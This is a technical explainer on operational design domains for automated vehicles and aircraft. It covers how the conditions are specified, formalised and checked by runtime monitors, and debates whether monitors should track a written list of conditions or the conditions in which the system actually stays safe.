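# Operational Design Domains for Autonomous Vehicles and the Monitors Meant to Capture Them

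## What an operational design domain is and what a monitor does

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated driving system, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, and often a certain place. A runtime monitor is a program that reads measurements while the vehicle drives and reports whether the system is inside its ODD or about to leave it. Human drivers judge conditions themselves when they slow down in fog or decide against a trip on ice. When software does all the driving, it also has to do this monitoring.

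The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), a taxonomy of driving automation published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These conditions may include limits on environment, geography or time of day, or require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. The first edition used the term "driving mode", but SAE International later dropped it because it left out many of the conditions that matter. ISO published an equivalent edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, in 2021, and it is now due for revision. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy. They find a gap between the clarity it offers and what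 its audience understands, but concede that a plainly better taxonomy is hard to propose.

ODDs vary a good deal in what they specify. They nearly always specify road type, sometimes with details such as lane markings, roadside barriers or a median strip. They can also specify place, such as a city district or a single route, as well as weather, light, traffic and speed. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a fenced-off seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads.

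Vehicle state fits less neatly into the ODD. Speed clearly belongs there, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft landing, describes ODD monitors that check vehicle state along with the environment. But SAE International calls a dead radar or a seized brake a "system failure", not an ODD exit. People confuse the two partly because they call for much the same response.

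A driving feature has only one ODD, which may include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. If even one does not, the feature is outside its ODD. This can happen even when driving conditions improve. For example, a feature built for traffic jams leaves its ODD when the traffic clears. Each ODD belongs to a feature rather than to the whole car, since one car may have several features with different ODDs. A United Nations drafting proposal on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page would likewise replace "The ADS" with "An ADS feature" in the guidance on operation outside the ODD.

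The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain. They generally reflect what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that business considerations, such as revenue and risk management, may also shape them. The declared domain can therefore be much narrower than the range of conditions in which the car would drive safely. It can also include unsafe conditions if the developers have misjudged their system.

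### Who has to notice an exit, and who has to respond

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by who does which part of the dynamic driving task. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole task, so the term applies only from Level 3 upwards. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises.

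| Level | Who has to notice that the ODD is ending | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The ADS | A human user, after the ADS has issued a request to intervene |
| 4 | The ADS | The ADS, although a passenger may choose to take over |
| 5 | Nobody, since the ODD has no limits | The ADS, if conditions become unmanageable for any driver |

The important change comes at Level 3. SAE International says that Level 3 and 4 features "monitor and enforce their ODD limitations while engaged", while driver support features at Levels 1 and 2 do not. A Level 3 user does not have to watch the road or the system, and only has to be receptive. J3016 compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored it. If a Level 3 ADS fails to detect that the vehicle is leaving its ODD, it does not ask the user to take over, and the user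 has no reason to start watching the road.

At Level 4, even the response no longer depends on a human. A motorway feature may alert its passenger shortly before the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep, the ADS has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the design limits on weather, place and time of day, but the system would still have to recognise conditions that require it to pull over, such as a white-out or a flooded road.

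These levels assign roles but do not predict behavior. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the feature to do, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still designated as the person ready to take over.

### The world, the design, the present moment and the scenario

The manufacturer of a hypothetical motorway feature permits its use on divided roads, at up to 130 km/h, in daylight, when there is no heavy rain or ice. Any discussion of such a feature involves four different things, often with similar names.

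The widest domain is the operational domain, a term that *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) uses for the whole of a geographic region and its environmental conditions over a period of time. For a motorway across a mountain range over one winter, that includes night, black ice, fog, roadworks and the occasional car driving on the wrong carriageway.

The ODD is the subset of this that the developers designed for. Once they have written it down as permitted and excluded conditions, it is a declared ODD. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), ODDs "necessarily remain approximations" of the real conditions they represent. The invented list, for example, leaves out fog, low sun, and how much rain counts as heavy.

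The current operational domain is the set of conditions the vehicle is in now, as far as it can measure them. If a thin film of ice covers a bridge and the vehicle has only an air thermometer reading two degrees above zero, the road is outside the ODD, but the vehicle's measurements still fall within it.

A scenario is a sequence of events, such as a lorry pulling out, the car behind it braking and the ADS changing lane. The same sequence can take place at noon on a dry road, inside the ODD of the example, or at midnight, outside it. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, explains that the kinds of scenario a vehicle may meet still depend on its ODD. It contrasts a motorway system limited to dry, divided, four-lane roads with low-speed shuttles that share city streets with pedestrians and cyclists. A lorry that cuts in sharply is a difficult scenario within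 the motorway ODD, and the driving system is supposed to cope with it. A monitor that raised an alarm at every such event would be detecting difficult scenarios rather than departures from the ODD.

### From measurements to a warning

SAE International uses "monitor" broadly to mean real-time sensing and processing of data by a human or a machine. It distinguishes between monitoring the user, the driving environment, the vehicle's performance and the automation's performance. An ODD monitor may need data on all of these except perhaps the user. Its input is an observation trace, the sequence of measurements available on board, such as camera images, rain sensor readings, wheel speeds, map position and the time. The trace never contains the full state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

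A monitor's output can be a single bit indicating whether the vehicle is inside or outside its ODD, but a forecast is more useful. The monitor in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to exit its ODD. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the monitor must warn. If the vehicle will leave its ODD at time *t*, and the response takes *h* seconds, the warning must come by *t* − *h*. At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second, so if *h* is ten seconds (a figure chosen only for illustration), the warning must come at least 360 metres or so before the boundary.

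*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) separates this chain into steps for automated trucks that run between freight hubs. To argue that such a truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, a developer has to show that the truck correctly classifies the value of each ODD parameter, recognises an exit by comparing the observed conditions with the permitted ones, and then performs a manoeuvre that brings it to safety. In the motorway example, most of the difficulty lies in detecting that the rain is heavy, because even a correct comparison rule gives the wrong result if the sensor reports heavy rain as drizzle.

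Duration complicates the comparison. SAE International says that a brief change, such as a sudden shower or a short stretch of faded lane lines, is not necessarily an ODD exit. Its example is a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines briefly disappear, the feature keeps driving by using a digital map or following the car ahead, and it issues a request to intervene only when the lines disappear again for longer. This is sensible engineering, but on this reading the ADS determines when a change in conditions calls for a fallback, so an outsider who has only the list of permitted conditions cannot always tell whether an exit has occurred.

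A monitor can fail to raise an alarm when the system leaves its ODD (a missed exit) or raise one when the system has not left (a false alarm). The truck study proposes tracking how often vehicles in service fail to detect snowfall, which is one source of missed exits.

When a monitor misses an exit from the ODD, there may be no visible sign at first. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that a vehicle may keep driving normally outside its ODD even though it has lost the ability to bring itself safely to a stop. If something then fails, whether the vehicle can still stop safely becomes "a matter of luck". The paper also notes that a vehicle near the boundary may cross it many times unperceived, and that sharply defined switching points could produce such rapid changes. Rain that hovers around the threshold for "heavy" would have this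 effect. A monitor could reduce the rapid switching by using two thresholds, as thermostats do, one for switching the feature off and another for switching it back on, but this would keep the feature out of service for longer.

False alarms are also a problem, because each one may hand control to a person unnecessarily or stop a car on a fast road for no reason. Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other, since a monitor could catch every exit from the domain by always raising the alarm, or avoid all false alarms by never raising it. A perfect monitor would make neither error, and how close a real one can come depends on what can be inferred from its observations.

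### What an alarm sets off

The mildest response is restricted driving, in which the vehicle slows down, leaves a longer gap or stops changing lanes. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) treats this degraded operation and stopping as the two automatic fallbacks when the system can no longer meet the requirements of its ODD. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) stresses that monitoring can trigger degradation before normal driving becomes unsafe, and cites 2024 work by Jiang and colleagues that links ODD monitoring to degraded vehicle behaviour. In the motorway example, the vehicle might first slow from 130 to 90 km/h as the rain gets heavier. Because the vehicle has this option besides driving normally or stopping, a monitor that reports how close it is to the ODD boundary is more useful than one that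 reports only whether it is inside.

The standard response at Level 3 is handover to a human. The ADS requests the handover and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. If the user does not react for a prolonged period, a separate vehicle function, which SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, can bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path.

At Level 4 the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to a depot. The condition can still be dangerous despite its name, for example when a car stops in a motorway lane. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which the timing of the manoeuvre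 and the way the vehicle stopped affected safety after a fault.

Any of these responses may take place outside the ODD, which *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* allows temporarily while the ADS performs the fallback. If the warning comes only at the boundary, the vehicle has to carry out this delicate manoeuvre in conditions that its normal driving was not designed for, for example by braking on ice.

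### What the monitor is supposed to capture

"Inside the ODD" has no settled meaning, although the discussion so far assumes one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* calls the concept "not well-defined". SAE International defines an ODD as the conditions for which a system is designed, while ASAM defines it as the environment in which a vehicle can drive safely. These definitions cover the same conditions only if the design is perfect.

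On one view, the monitor should capture a written list of operating conditions. ISO's *Road Vehicles* specification for operational design domains (ODDs) sets requirements for a hierarchy of these conditions and for the format in which developers use that hierarchy to define an ODD. The monitor then checks current conditions against those the developer has declared.

Others want the monitor to capture the conditions in which the system actually stays safe, whether or not anyone has written them down. These conditions form the behavioural ODD, which depends on a safety specification, a rule such as "no collision" or "stay in lane". *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the ODD this way, as the conditions in which using the machine-learning components does not endanger the system.

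*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) focuses on the learned model inside the system. It represents the world as a set W, the ODD as a region C within W, and the model as a region M that approximates C. Because M is only an approximation, the vehicle can be inside its ODD and still meet an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data. The monitor should therefore check whether inputs fall within the model scope, the set of inputs on which that particular model is correct. Listing those inputs instead may not be possible, since engineers often use machine learning exactly where they cannot write a full specification.

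The motorway feature shows how much these can differ. Low sun on a wet road just after a shower meets all of the feature's written conditions, but the cameras may fail to detect the lane and the car may drift. The car may drive without difficulty through heavy rain on an empty, straight road at 60 km/h, even though the rain breaks a written condition. Unfamiliar orange markings at roadworks may lie outside the model's training data even if the car stays in its lane by following the vehicle ahead.

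Which of these boundaries a monitor should track depends on what it has to achieve. Guidance from the University of York on the assurance of autonomous systems calls for a demonstration that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the vehicle can detect the boundary from the measurements it has, with enough road left to respond. It also depends on whether the boundary can be certified, meaning that a developer can show an independent assessor evidence that the monitor draws it in the right place. A list of conditions is easy for an assessor to read but may leave out the low sun. A learned monitor might detect it, but would need assurance of its own. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves neural detectors out of its method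 because, in a safety-by-design setting, a learned detector would itself require another ODD.

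## The domain as a written list of conditions to check

The simplest view is that a monitor should capture each condition on the developer's declared list. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can read on that list that a feature does not work in heavy rain, and ask whether it belongs in a city with regular cloudbursts. A regulator can compare the same entry with the developer's test records and look for tests in rain. The monitor is a small program that compares values with limits, so engineers can examine it without understanding the neural networks that steer the car. When it raises an alarm, it can report which condition failed. This helps because the vehicle can correct some violations itself, for instance by slowing down, but can do nothing about rain.

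Writing the list in advance also commits the developer to it. Otherwise, the developer could respond to any crash by claiming that the car was never meant for those conditions.

Andreas Richter, who manages the ODD programme at Volkswagen's commercial vehicles division, made a similar case in a talk reported in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026). He called for definitions that both people and machines can read without ambiguity. He said that developers first wanted ODD definitions for scenario-based testing but now also need them for approving and operating vehicles, and that a single definition keeps manufacturers and authorities working from the same text.

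### How developers build the list

Developers start from a taxonomy, a catalogue of attributes that might matter, and state which values of each attribute they permit. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), better known by its number, PAS 1883, sorts the attributes into three groups:

- Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels, roadworks and the road surface.
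- Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity, such as a satellite positioning signal.
- Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

Each group divides into finer attributes. Under the road surface, for example, a developer can distinguish asphalt from cobblestones, potholes from ruts, and a wet road from standing water. For rain, the developer has to give an intensity in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area over which it applies. BSI suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above that. It also warns that the intensity at the car's exact location may be well above the average.

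A vague entry commits the developer to more than a detailed one does. Under PAS 1883, if a developer permits "rain" without further detail, the system has to cope with every kind of rain, including cloudbursts. ISO's *Road Vehicles* specification (ISO 34503) has the same rule. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should specify light rain.

PAS 1883 includes a sample checklist. It permits motorways, A-roads and B-roads but not minor roads, and requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. It allows asphalt and concrete surfaces but not cobblestones or gravel. BSI then writes the same ODD as text, but adds that the vehicle may not use motorways when it rains. The checklist cannot express this rule because it treats each attribute separately.

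The text version also has problems. It permits curves with a "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]", which literally means a radius of less than two millimetres. A human reader will guess that BSI meant bends with a radius of more than 500 metres, but a program would apply the limit as written. In another example, from the Capri project's trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the checklist permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", while the text permits both at any depth. A monitor built from the text would accept deep snow that a monitor built from the checklist would reject.

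BSI withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025. ISO 34503, published in 2023, keeps the same three groups and adds requirements for how to write the definition. The boundaries have to be objective. Developers can include conditions, exclude them or make one depend on another. They can also attach durations, such as a two-minute limit on heavy rain. If they declare a zone, such as a port, everything inside it belongs to the ODD unless they explicitly exclude it.

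Both documents require the driving system to track its ODD attributes, and ISO adds that the system, or a human dispatcher, must be able to compare the declared ODD with the current operational domain. But both leave the monitoring requirements for individual attributes outside their scope, so neither specifies, for example, how accurately or how often the vehicle must measure rain.

ASAM's OpenODD format is meant to be read by computers as well as people. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025, which is still current. The format consists of a data model and rules for writing an ODD as YAML (a plain text format of nested names and values), as a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's language for test scenarios. Tools can translate a definition between these forms, which should prevent the kind of discrepancy found in the Capri example. OpenODD does not prescribe a taxonomy, so the developer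 has to choose one. According to Iggulden, Volkswagen is using OpenODD at MOIA America, its autonomous driving affiliate, and ASAM is working with SAE International on J3259, another ODD taxonomy.

A format also has to specify how to treat conditions the list does not mention. The list for the hypothetical motorway feature leaves out fog. The car may drive in fog under a permissive definition, which allows anything not excluded, but not under a restrictive one, which excludes anything not explicitly allowed. ASAM's concept paper uses these two modes to make every ODD complete relative to its taxonomy, meaning that each attribute falls either inside or outside the ODD. ASAM concedes that the taxonomy itself can never be exhaustive.

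### The list as a logical formula

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts the comparison between list and world into mathematical form. It starts with a set of attributes A₁, …, Aₙ, each with a set of possible values D₁, …, Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

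If the only attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether pedestrians are present (true or false), the operational domain has six elements. Adding speed as a real number makes it infinite.

A statement compares one attribute with one value, as in "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". An ODD specification is a statement, the negation of a specification, or two specifications joined by "and". The ODD is the set of all combinations in the operational domain for which the specification is true. Shakeri insists on distinguishing the ODD from its specification because the ODD may be infinite, while the specification is always a finite text. The finite specification makes monitoring practical, since the vehicle only has to evaluate a few comparisons instead of searching through the ODD.

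In these terms, the current operational domain (COD) is a single combination of measured values, and Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether it satisfies the specification:

COD ∈ ODD ⟺ Spec(COD) = true

Shakeri's example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at speeds "up to" 60 km/h. The formula writes the speed condition as "< 60 km/h", so a car driving at exactly 60 km/h satisfies the sentence but not the formula. The difference does not matter in practice here, but it shows that someone has to check the translation from words to logic.

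For the motorway feature, BSI's thresholds can replace the vague words. Daylight becomes ambient light above 2,000 lux, and the absence of heavy rain becomes a limit of 7.6 mm/h. The specification is then:

(road = divided) ∧ (speed ≤ 130) ∧ (light > 2,000) ∧ (rain ≤ 7.6) ∧ (ice = false)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The table evaluates the formula for three invented situations.

| Situation | Road | Speed (km/h) | Light (lux) | Rain (mm/h) | Ice | Result |
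|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day at noon | divided | 120 | 40,000 | 0 | false | true |
| Downpour in the afternoon | divided | 90 | 5,000 | 12 | false | false |
| Cold morning, ice sensor not responding | divided | 100 | 8,000 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

In the downpour, four of the five conditions hold, but the rain alone puts the vehicle outside its ODD. The vehicle has already slowed to 90 km/h, but this makes no difference because the list does not connect speed with rain.

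The cold morning does not fit Shakeri's definition, in which a specification can only be true or false. A common extension adds "unknown" as a third value. If any condition is false, the whole formula is false, even if another condition is unknown. If the same car were driving at night, the monitor could report an exit without any information about ice. But when all the other conditions hold, as on the cold morning, the result depends entirely on the missing value. The developer then has to decide what the vehicle should do. Every sensor dropout causes an alarm if unknown is treated as outside the ODD, but the car may drive onto ice without a warning if it is treated as inside.

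Shakeri's permissive assumption allows any value for an attribute that the specification leaves out, such as fog. It does not settle this case, because the specification includes ice and the vehicle currently cannot measure it. Shakeri leaves measurement error to later work.

Shakeri also leaves conditional and time-dependent statements to future work, but the grammar can already express some conditions. In an example from PAS 1883, a vehicle may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. "If it rains, the speed must not exceed 40" means the same as "it must not be the case that it rains and the speed exceeds 40", which needs only "not" and "and". Durations are harder to express because the formula applies to a single moment.

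### From the formula to running code

Once the list is a formula, software can check the list itself before anyone uses it to check the vehicle. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates ODDs and current conditions from YAML into input for Z3, a solver that determines whether any assignment of values can make a set of logical formulas true. If no assignment works for the ODD alone, the list contradicts itself, as it would if one part required lanes at least 3.7 metres wide and another required them to be no wider than 3.5 metres.

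The tool also checks individual situations. In the worked example, a parking assistant supports spaces that are longer than 12 metres and lie on a curve. It excludes spaces with puddles or snow if they are on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The tool is given a 13-metre space on a curve, on a snow-covered shoulder. The solver reports that this situation and the ODD cannot both hold, so the vehicle is outside its ODD. If the same snowy space were away from the shoulder and the lane, the vehicle would be inside its ODD, because the rule excludes snow only in those places.

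If the description of the situation left out the road surface, the solver could assign it any value. The ODD's conditions could then be satisfied, for example by dry asphalt, and the vehicle would count as inside. A cautious developer would instead check whether the known facts are compatible with being *outside* the ODD, and let the vehicle proceed only if they are not.

Rafie and colleagues tested the translation with 145 cases for which they knew the correct output. They also checked up to 5,000 situations against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results suggest that the software can handle long lists. The tests did not examine whether the parking assistant would be safe inside the ODD its developers wrote.

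A solver examines one snapshot at a time, but a moving vehicle produces measurements continuously, which stream-based monitoring is designed to handle. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) introduces RTLola, the real-time extension of the earlier monitoring language Lola. Each sensor supplies a stream of values over time. The engineer writes formulas that define new streams from existing ones and specifies the conditions that trigger an alarm.

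ISO's example, a limit of two minutes of heavy rain, is easy to express this way. The monitor computes the lowest rain intensity measured over the past 120 seconds and raises an alarm if that value is above 7.6 mm/h. A shower that lasts 90 seconds causes no alarm, because the window still includes lighter rain. Writing the duration into the list also lets outsiders work out from a recording of the rain measurements when the vehicle left its ODD, without relying on the driving system to filter out changes too brief to matter.

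The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has used RTLola to monitor ODDs in aviation. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) first builds a formal model of the ODD, covering both environmental conditions and the state of the system. It then transforms the model into an RTLola specification, from which the RTLola tools can produce a monitor. The monitor is meant to ensure that an aircraft uses a machine-learning function only in conditions where the function's developers expect it to be safe.

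Torens and Gupta (2025) give examples of conditions such an ODD may contain, including operation only between 10 am and 2 pm, an altitude range, limits on rain, snow and fog, and a geofence. A monitor checks the daytime rule by comparing the clock with two constants, and the geofence by testing whether the current position lies inside a polygon. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) applies ODD monitoring to learned components for future air taxis, which would use machine learning for vision-based tasks.

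*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes hardware monitors built from RTLola specifications for DLR's unmanned research aircraft. Before the aircraft flies, the tools check a specification for consistency and calculate the resources it needs. They then translate it into a configuration for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. Because the monitor runs on separate hardware, the researchers can guarantee that it does not interfere with the flight software. It would be much harder for an assessor to get this guarantee for a monitor that shared a processor with the driving software.

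*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reports a case study with the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter, using specifications derived from aviation safety standards and the company's own requirements. The researchers placed translation layers between the aircraft and the monitor so that changing one would require as few changes as possible to the other. In a test flight, the monitor sent its results to the remote pilot's ground station. It did not trigger any manoeuvres itself; the researchers leave that as the next step.

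All of this evidence comes from aircraft. It shows that engineers can turn written rules into a monitor that runs on board, but it does not establish that the same method will work in cars. An aircraft's instruments directly provide its altitude, its position and the time of day. A car's list includes conditions such as worn lane markings, pedestrians and standing water, which the car has to recognise in camera images or other sensor data before any rule can use them. The rule "no pedestrians" is easy to write in RTLola, but the monitor that checks it can be no more accurate than the detector that looks for pedestrians.

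Some conditions can also be checked outside the vehicle. The NDS Association, which develops a map format for cars, describes a system in which a server evaluates ODD attributes using road data, reports from other vehicles and, where necessary, human supervision. The server then marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited, and the car combines this with its own evaluation. The server may have data on roadworks long before the car can detect them. But a "prohibited" label doesn't identify which condition failed, so the car cannot determine whether driving more slowly would help.

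### When a failure shrinks the domain

A declared ODD normally lists the conditions a vehicle can handle when it is in working order. If the forward radar fails on the motorway, the road, weather and light have not changed and the formula for the motorway feature is still true, so this is a system failure rather than an ODD exit. But the vehicle may no longer be able to handle all the conditions on the list.

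*Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, 2018), a University of Waterloo thesis, proposes that a vehicle keep a version of its ODD on board and modify it to match the vehicle's current capabilities. Colwell and colleagues also presented the concept in a conference paper that year. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the chain of components. System health monitors check for faults, and a manager uses their reports to determine the restricted operational domain. Another monitor checks whether the system is operating within that domain, and a supervisor selects a mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

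Suppose that the motorway feature loses its forward radar while driving at 120 km/h in light rain. A health monitor notices that the radar has stopped sending data and reports the fault. The manager finds that without radar the car must rely on its cameras, for which the developers have set a maximum of 80 km/h and permitted no rain. (These limits are invented.) It adds both conditions to the formula:

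Spec ∧ (speed ≤ 80) ∧ (rain = 0)

The vehicle was inside its ODD a moment earlier, but its speed and the rain now put it outside the restricted domain. It can brake to correct its speed, but the rain would still keep it outside, so the supervisor has to bring it to a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over onto the shoulder. If the same radar failed on a dry day, the vehicle could slow to 80 km/h and continue to the next exit.

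Colwell's approach lets the response to a fault depend on where the vehicle is and what still works. With a fixed response, the car in this example would either stop after every fault, sometimes halting on a motorway unnecessarily, or ignore the fault and keep driving at 120 km/h with poorer sensing.

Colwell implemented the approach to prove that it was viable, and reports in the thesis that the proof of concept showed promising directions for future work and brought Waterloo's research vehicle closer to Level 4. A working implementation is evidence that the components can be built and connected. To show that the approach makes driving safer, researchers would need to inject many different faults and compare the results with those of a simpler system that always stops.

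Nolte and colleagues see a limitation in most such systems, which often treat monitoring as an additional "layer" rather than an integral part of the vehicle. They note that Colwell and colleagues considered closer integration but left feeding the monitoring results into the driving algorithms to future work. If the component that plans manoeuvres does not receive the new limit of 80 km/h, for example, it may start to overtake a lorry at 100 km/h instead of staying behind it, and the supervisor then has to break off the manoeuvre halfway.

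They propose that the vehicle adapt its tactical decisions to its remaining capabilities and also have a separate fallback layer, which may still be necessary because those decisions can take seconds and some faults require a much faster reaction. This criticism concerns how the vehicle uses the restricted domain, not whether the domain should be written down.

Writing the restrictions is harder. The speed limit might be 80 km/h if the radar fails and 60 km/h if the forward camera fails. If both fail, a manager that only applied these two restrictions would let the car drive at 60 km/h with neither sensor working. The developers have to anticipate this combination and write a separate rule for it.

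### Conditions that are acceptable alone but not together

The main objection to the list is that a vehicle can satisfy every entry and still be unsafe. Conditions may interact, or a category may be so broad that it covers both easy and dangerous cases.

Braking illustrates the first problem. Ignoring reaction time, a car on a level road needs a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 130 km/h, that is about 83 metres on a dry road with *μ* = 0.8 and about 166 metres on a wet road with *μ* = 0.4. If the car can reliably detect a stationary obstacle only up to 120 metres away, it can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. The motorway feature permits both 130 km/h and a road wet from light rain, so the car can hit the obstacle while meeting every condition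 on the list.

If the list sets a separate limit for each condition, the developer must either exclude all wet roads or lower the maximum speed everywhere to about 110 km/h, at which the car can stop within 120 metres even in the wet. Either choice rules out a good deal of driving that would be safe.

Defenders of the list can fairly reply that nothing restricts it to separate limits. The parking assistant's rule about snow on the shoulder is already a combined condition. The developer can also add a condition that speed must not exceed 110 km/h when the road is wet, or write the braking formula itself into the specification. BSI recognises that a table may miss such dependencies and advises developers to consider combinations of weather, such as heavy rainfall with a strong breeze. ISO requires developers to express dependencies between attributes in a prescribed format.

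The same reply applies to categories that are too coarse. "Daylight" on the motorway feature's list includes low sun, but PAS 1883 has attributes for the sun's elevation and its position relative to the car, so the developer can exclude driving on a wet road when the sun is low and straight ahead. The revised list is still readable, and a monitor can check it from the time, the map and the condition of the road surface.

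It is difficult to find out which combinations of attributes need a rule. Thirty attributes with only two values each produce 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion possible situations. Rafie and colleagues' results suggest that a computer can check a very long list, but the developer still has to decide what to put on it. Being easy to read is one of the main arguments for having a list, and each new exception makes it a little harder to read. An assessor can easily follow five conditions but may miss a mistake in a list of four hundred.

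Some interactions will also be missing because nobody has thought of them. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition covers every attribute or occurrence a vehicle may meet where it is deployed. A developer may learn about the low sun only after a test car has drifted out of its lane. The conditions at the time satisfied the declared ODD, so checking them against the list would not have revealed the mistake. The developer corrects the list because the car did something unsafe, and so judges it by whether the car drives safely, which is not one of the listed conditions.

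## Why a perfect monitor must encode the conditions in which the system stays safe

If developers correct the list whenever the car does something unsafe, they could define the domain by safety from the start. Hazem Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and several colleagues have worked on this approach since 2021, and *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* gives their safety-based definition. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, similarly describes the ODD as the environment in which a driving system operates and satisfies its safety requirements.

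The case for this view is that the monitor is there to prevent crashes, such as the one that low sun might cause on the motorway. It can only do so if it raises an alarm in the conditions where the car would fail, whether or not the list includes them.

It is also often easier to state what a car must not do than to list the conditions in which it will operate safely. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, observe that engineers usually understand the requirements on an autonomous system well, but do not fully know in which environments the system will meet them. In one of their examples, engineers train a network on labelled pictures to track speed signs. Its performance on the road may also depend on the weather and the car's speed, but tests on the pictures alone do not show the effect of either.

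The main case is TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the taxiing aircraft is from the centreline of the runway. In simulations of clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow confused the network, and the aircraft left the runway in most runs. Under heavy cloud there was no shadow, and a monitor trained on the simulations raised far fewer alarms. Yet anyone writing a list of permitted conditions for such a system would probably include clear afternoons sooner than heavy cloud.

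### The formal definition

Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, restates the group's definition. It has four ingredients:

- *C* is the set of executions the system can produce. An execution, written τ, records step by step what happens to the system and how it responds.
- The function *obs* turns an execution into an observation trace σ, the part of it that the monitor receives.
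- φ is the safety specification, in the form of the set of all executions that keep the rule.
- *d* is the prediction horizon, as a number of steps.

The ODD, written ⟦D⟧, is then a set of observation traces:

σ ∈ ⟦D⟧ ⟺ for every τ ∈ C with obs(τ) = σ, and every τ′ of d steps with τ·τ′ ∈ C: τ·τ′ ∈ φ

Here τ·τ′ means τ followed by another *d* steps. In words, a trace is in the ODD if every execution that could have produced it satisfies the safety specification, whatever the system and its surroundings do over the next *d* steps.

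The condition τ·τ′ ∈ C limits the continuations to ones the system can produce. Cluitmans's formula omits this condition, so it covers every conceivable sequence of *d* steps, including one in which the car jumps sideways into a barrier. Read literally, the formula would exclude almost every trace. Cluitmans's verbal explanation is about what the system is certain to do, so the narrower reading is the sensible one. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) draws a related distinction between monitors that treat every behaviour as possible and those that use knowledge of the traces a system can produce. Some properties are monitorable only with such knowledge.

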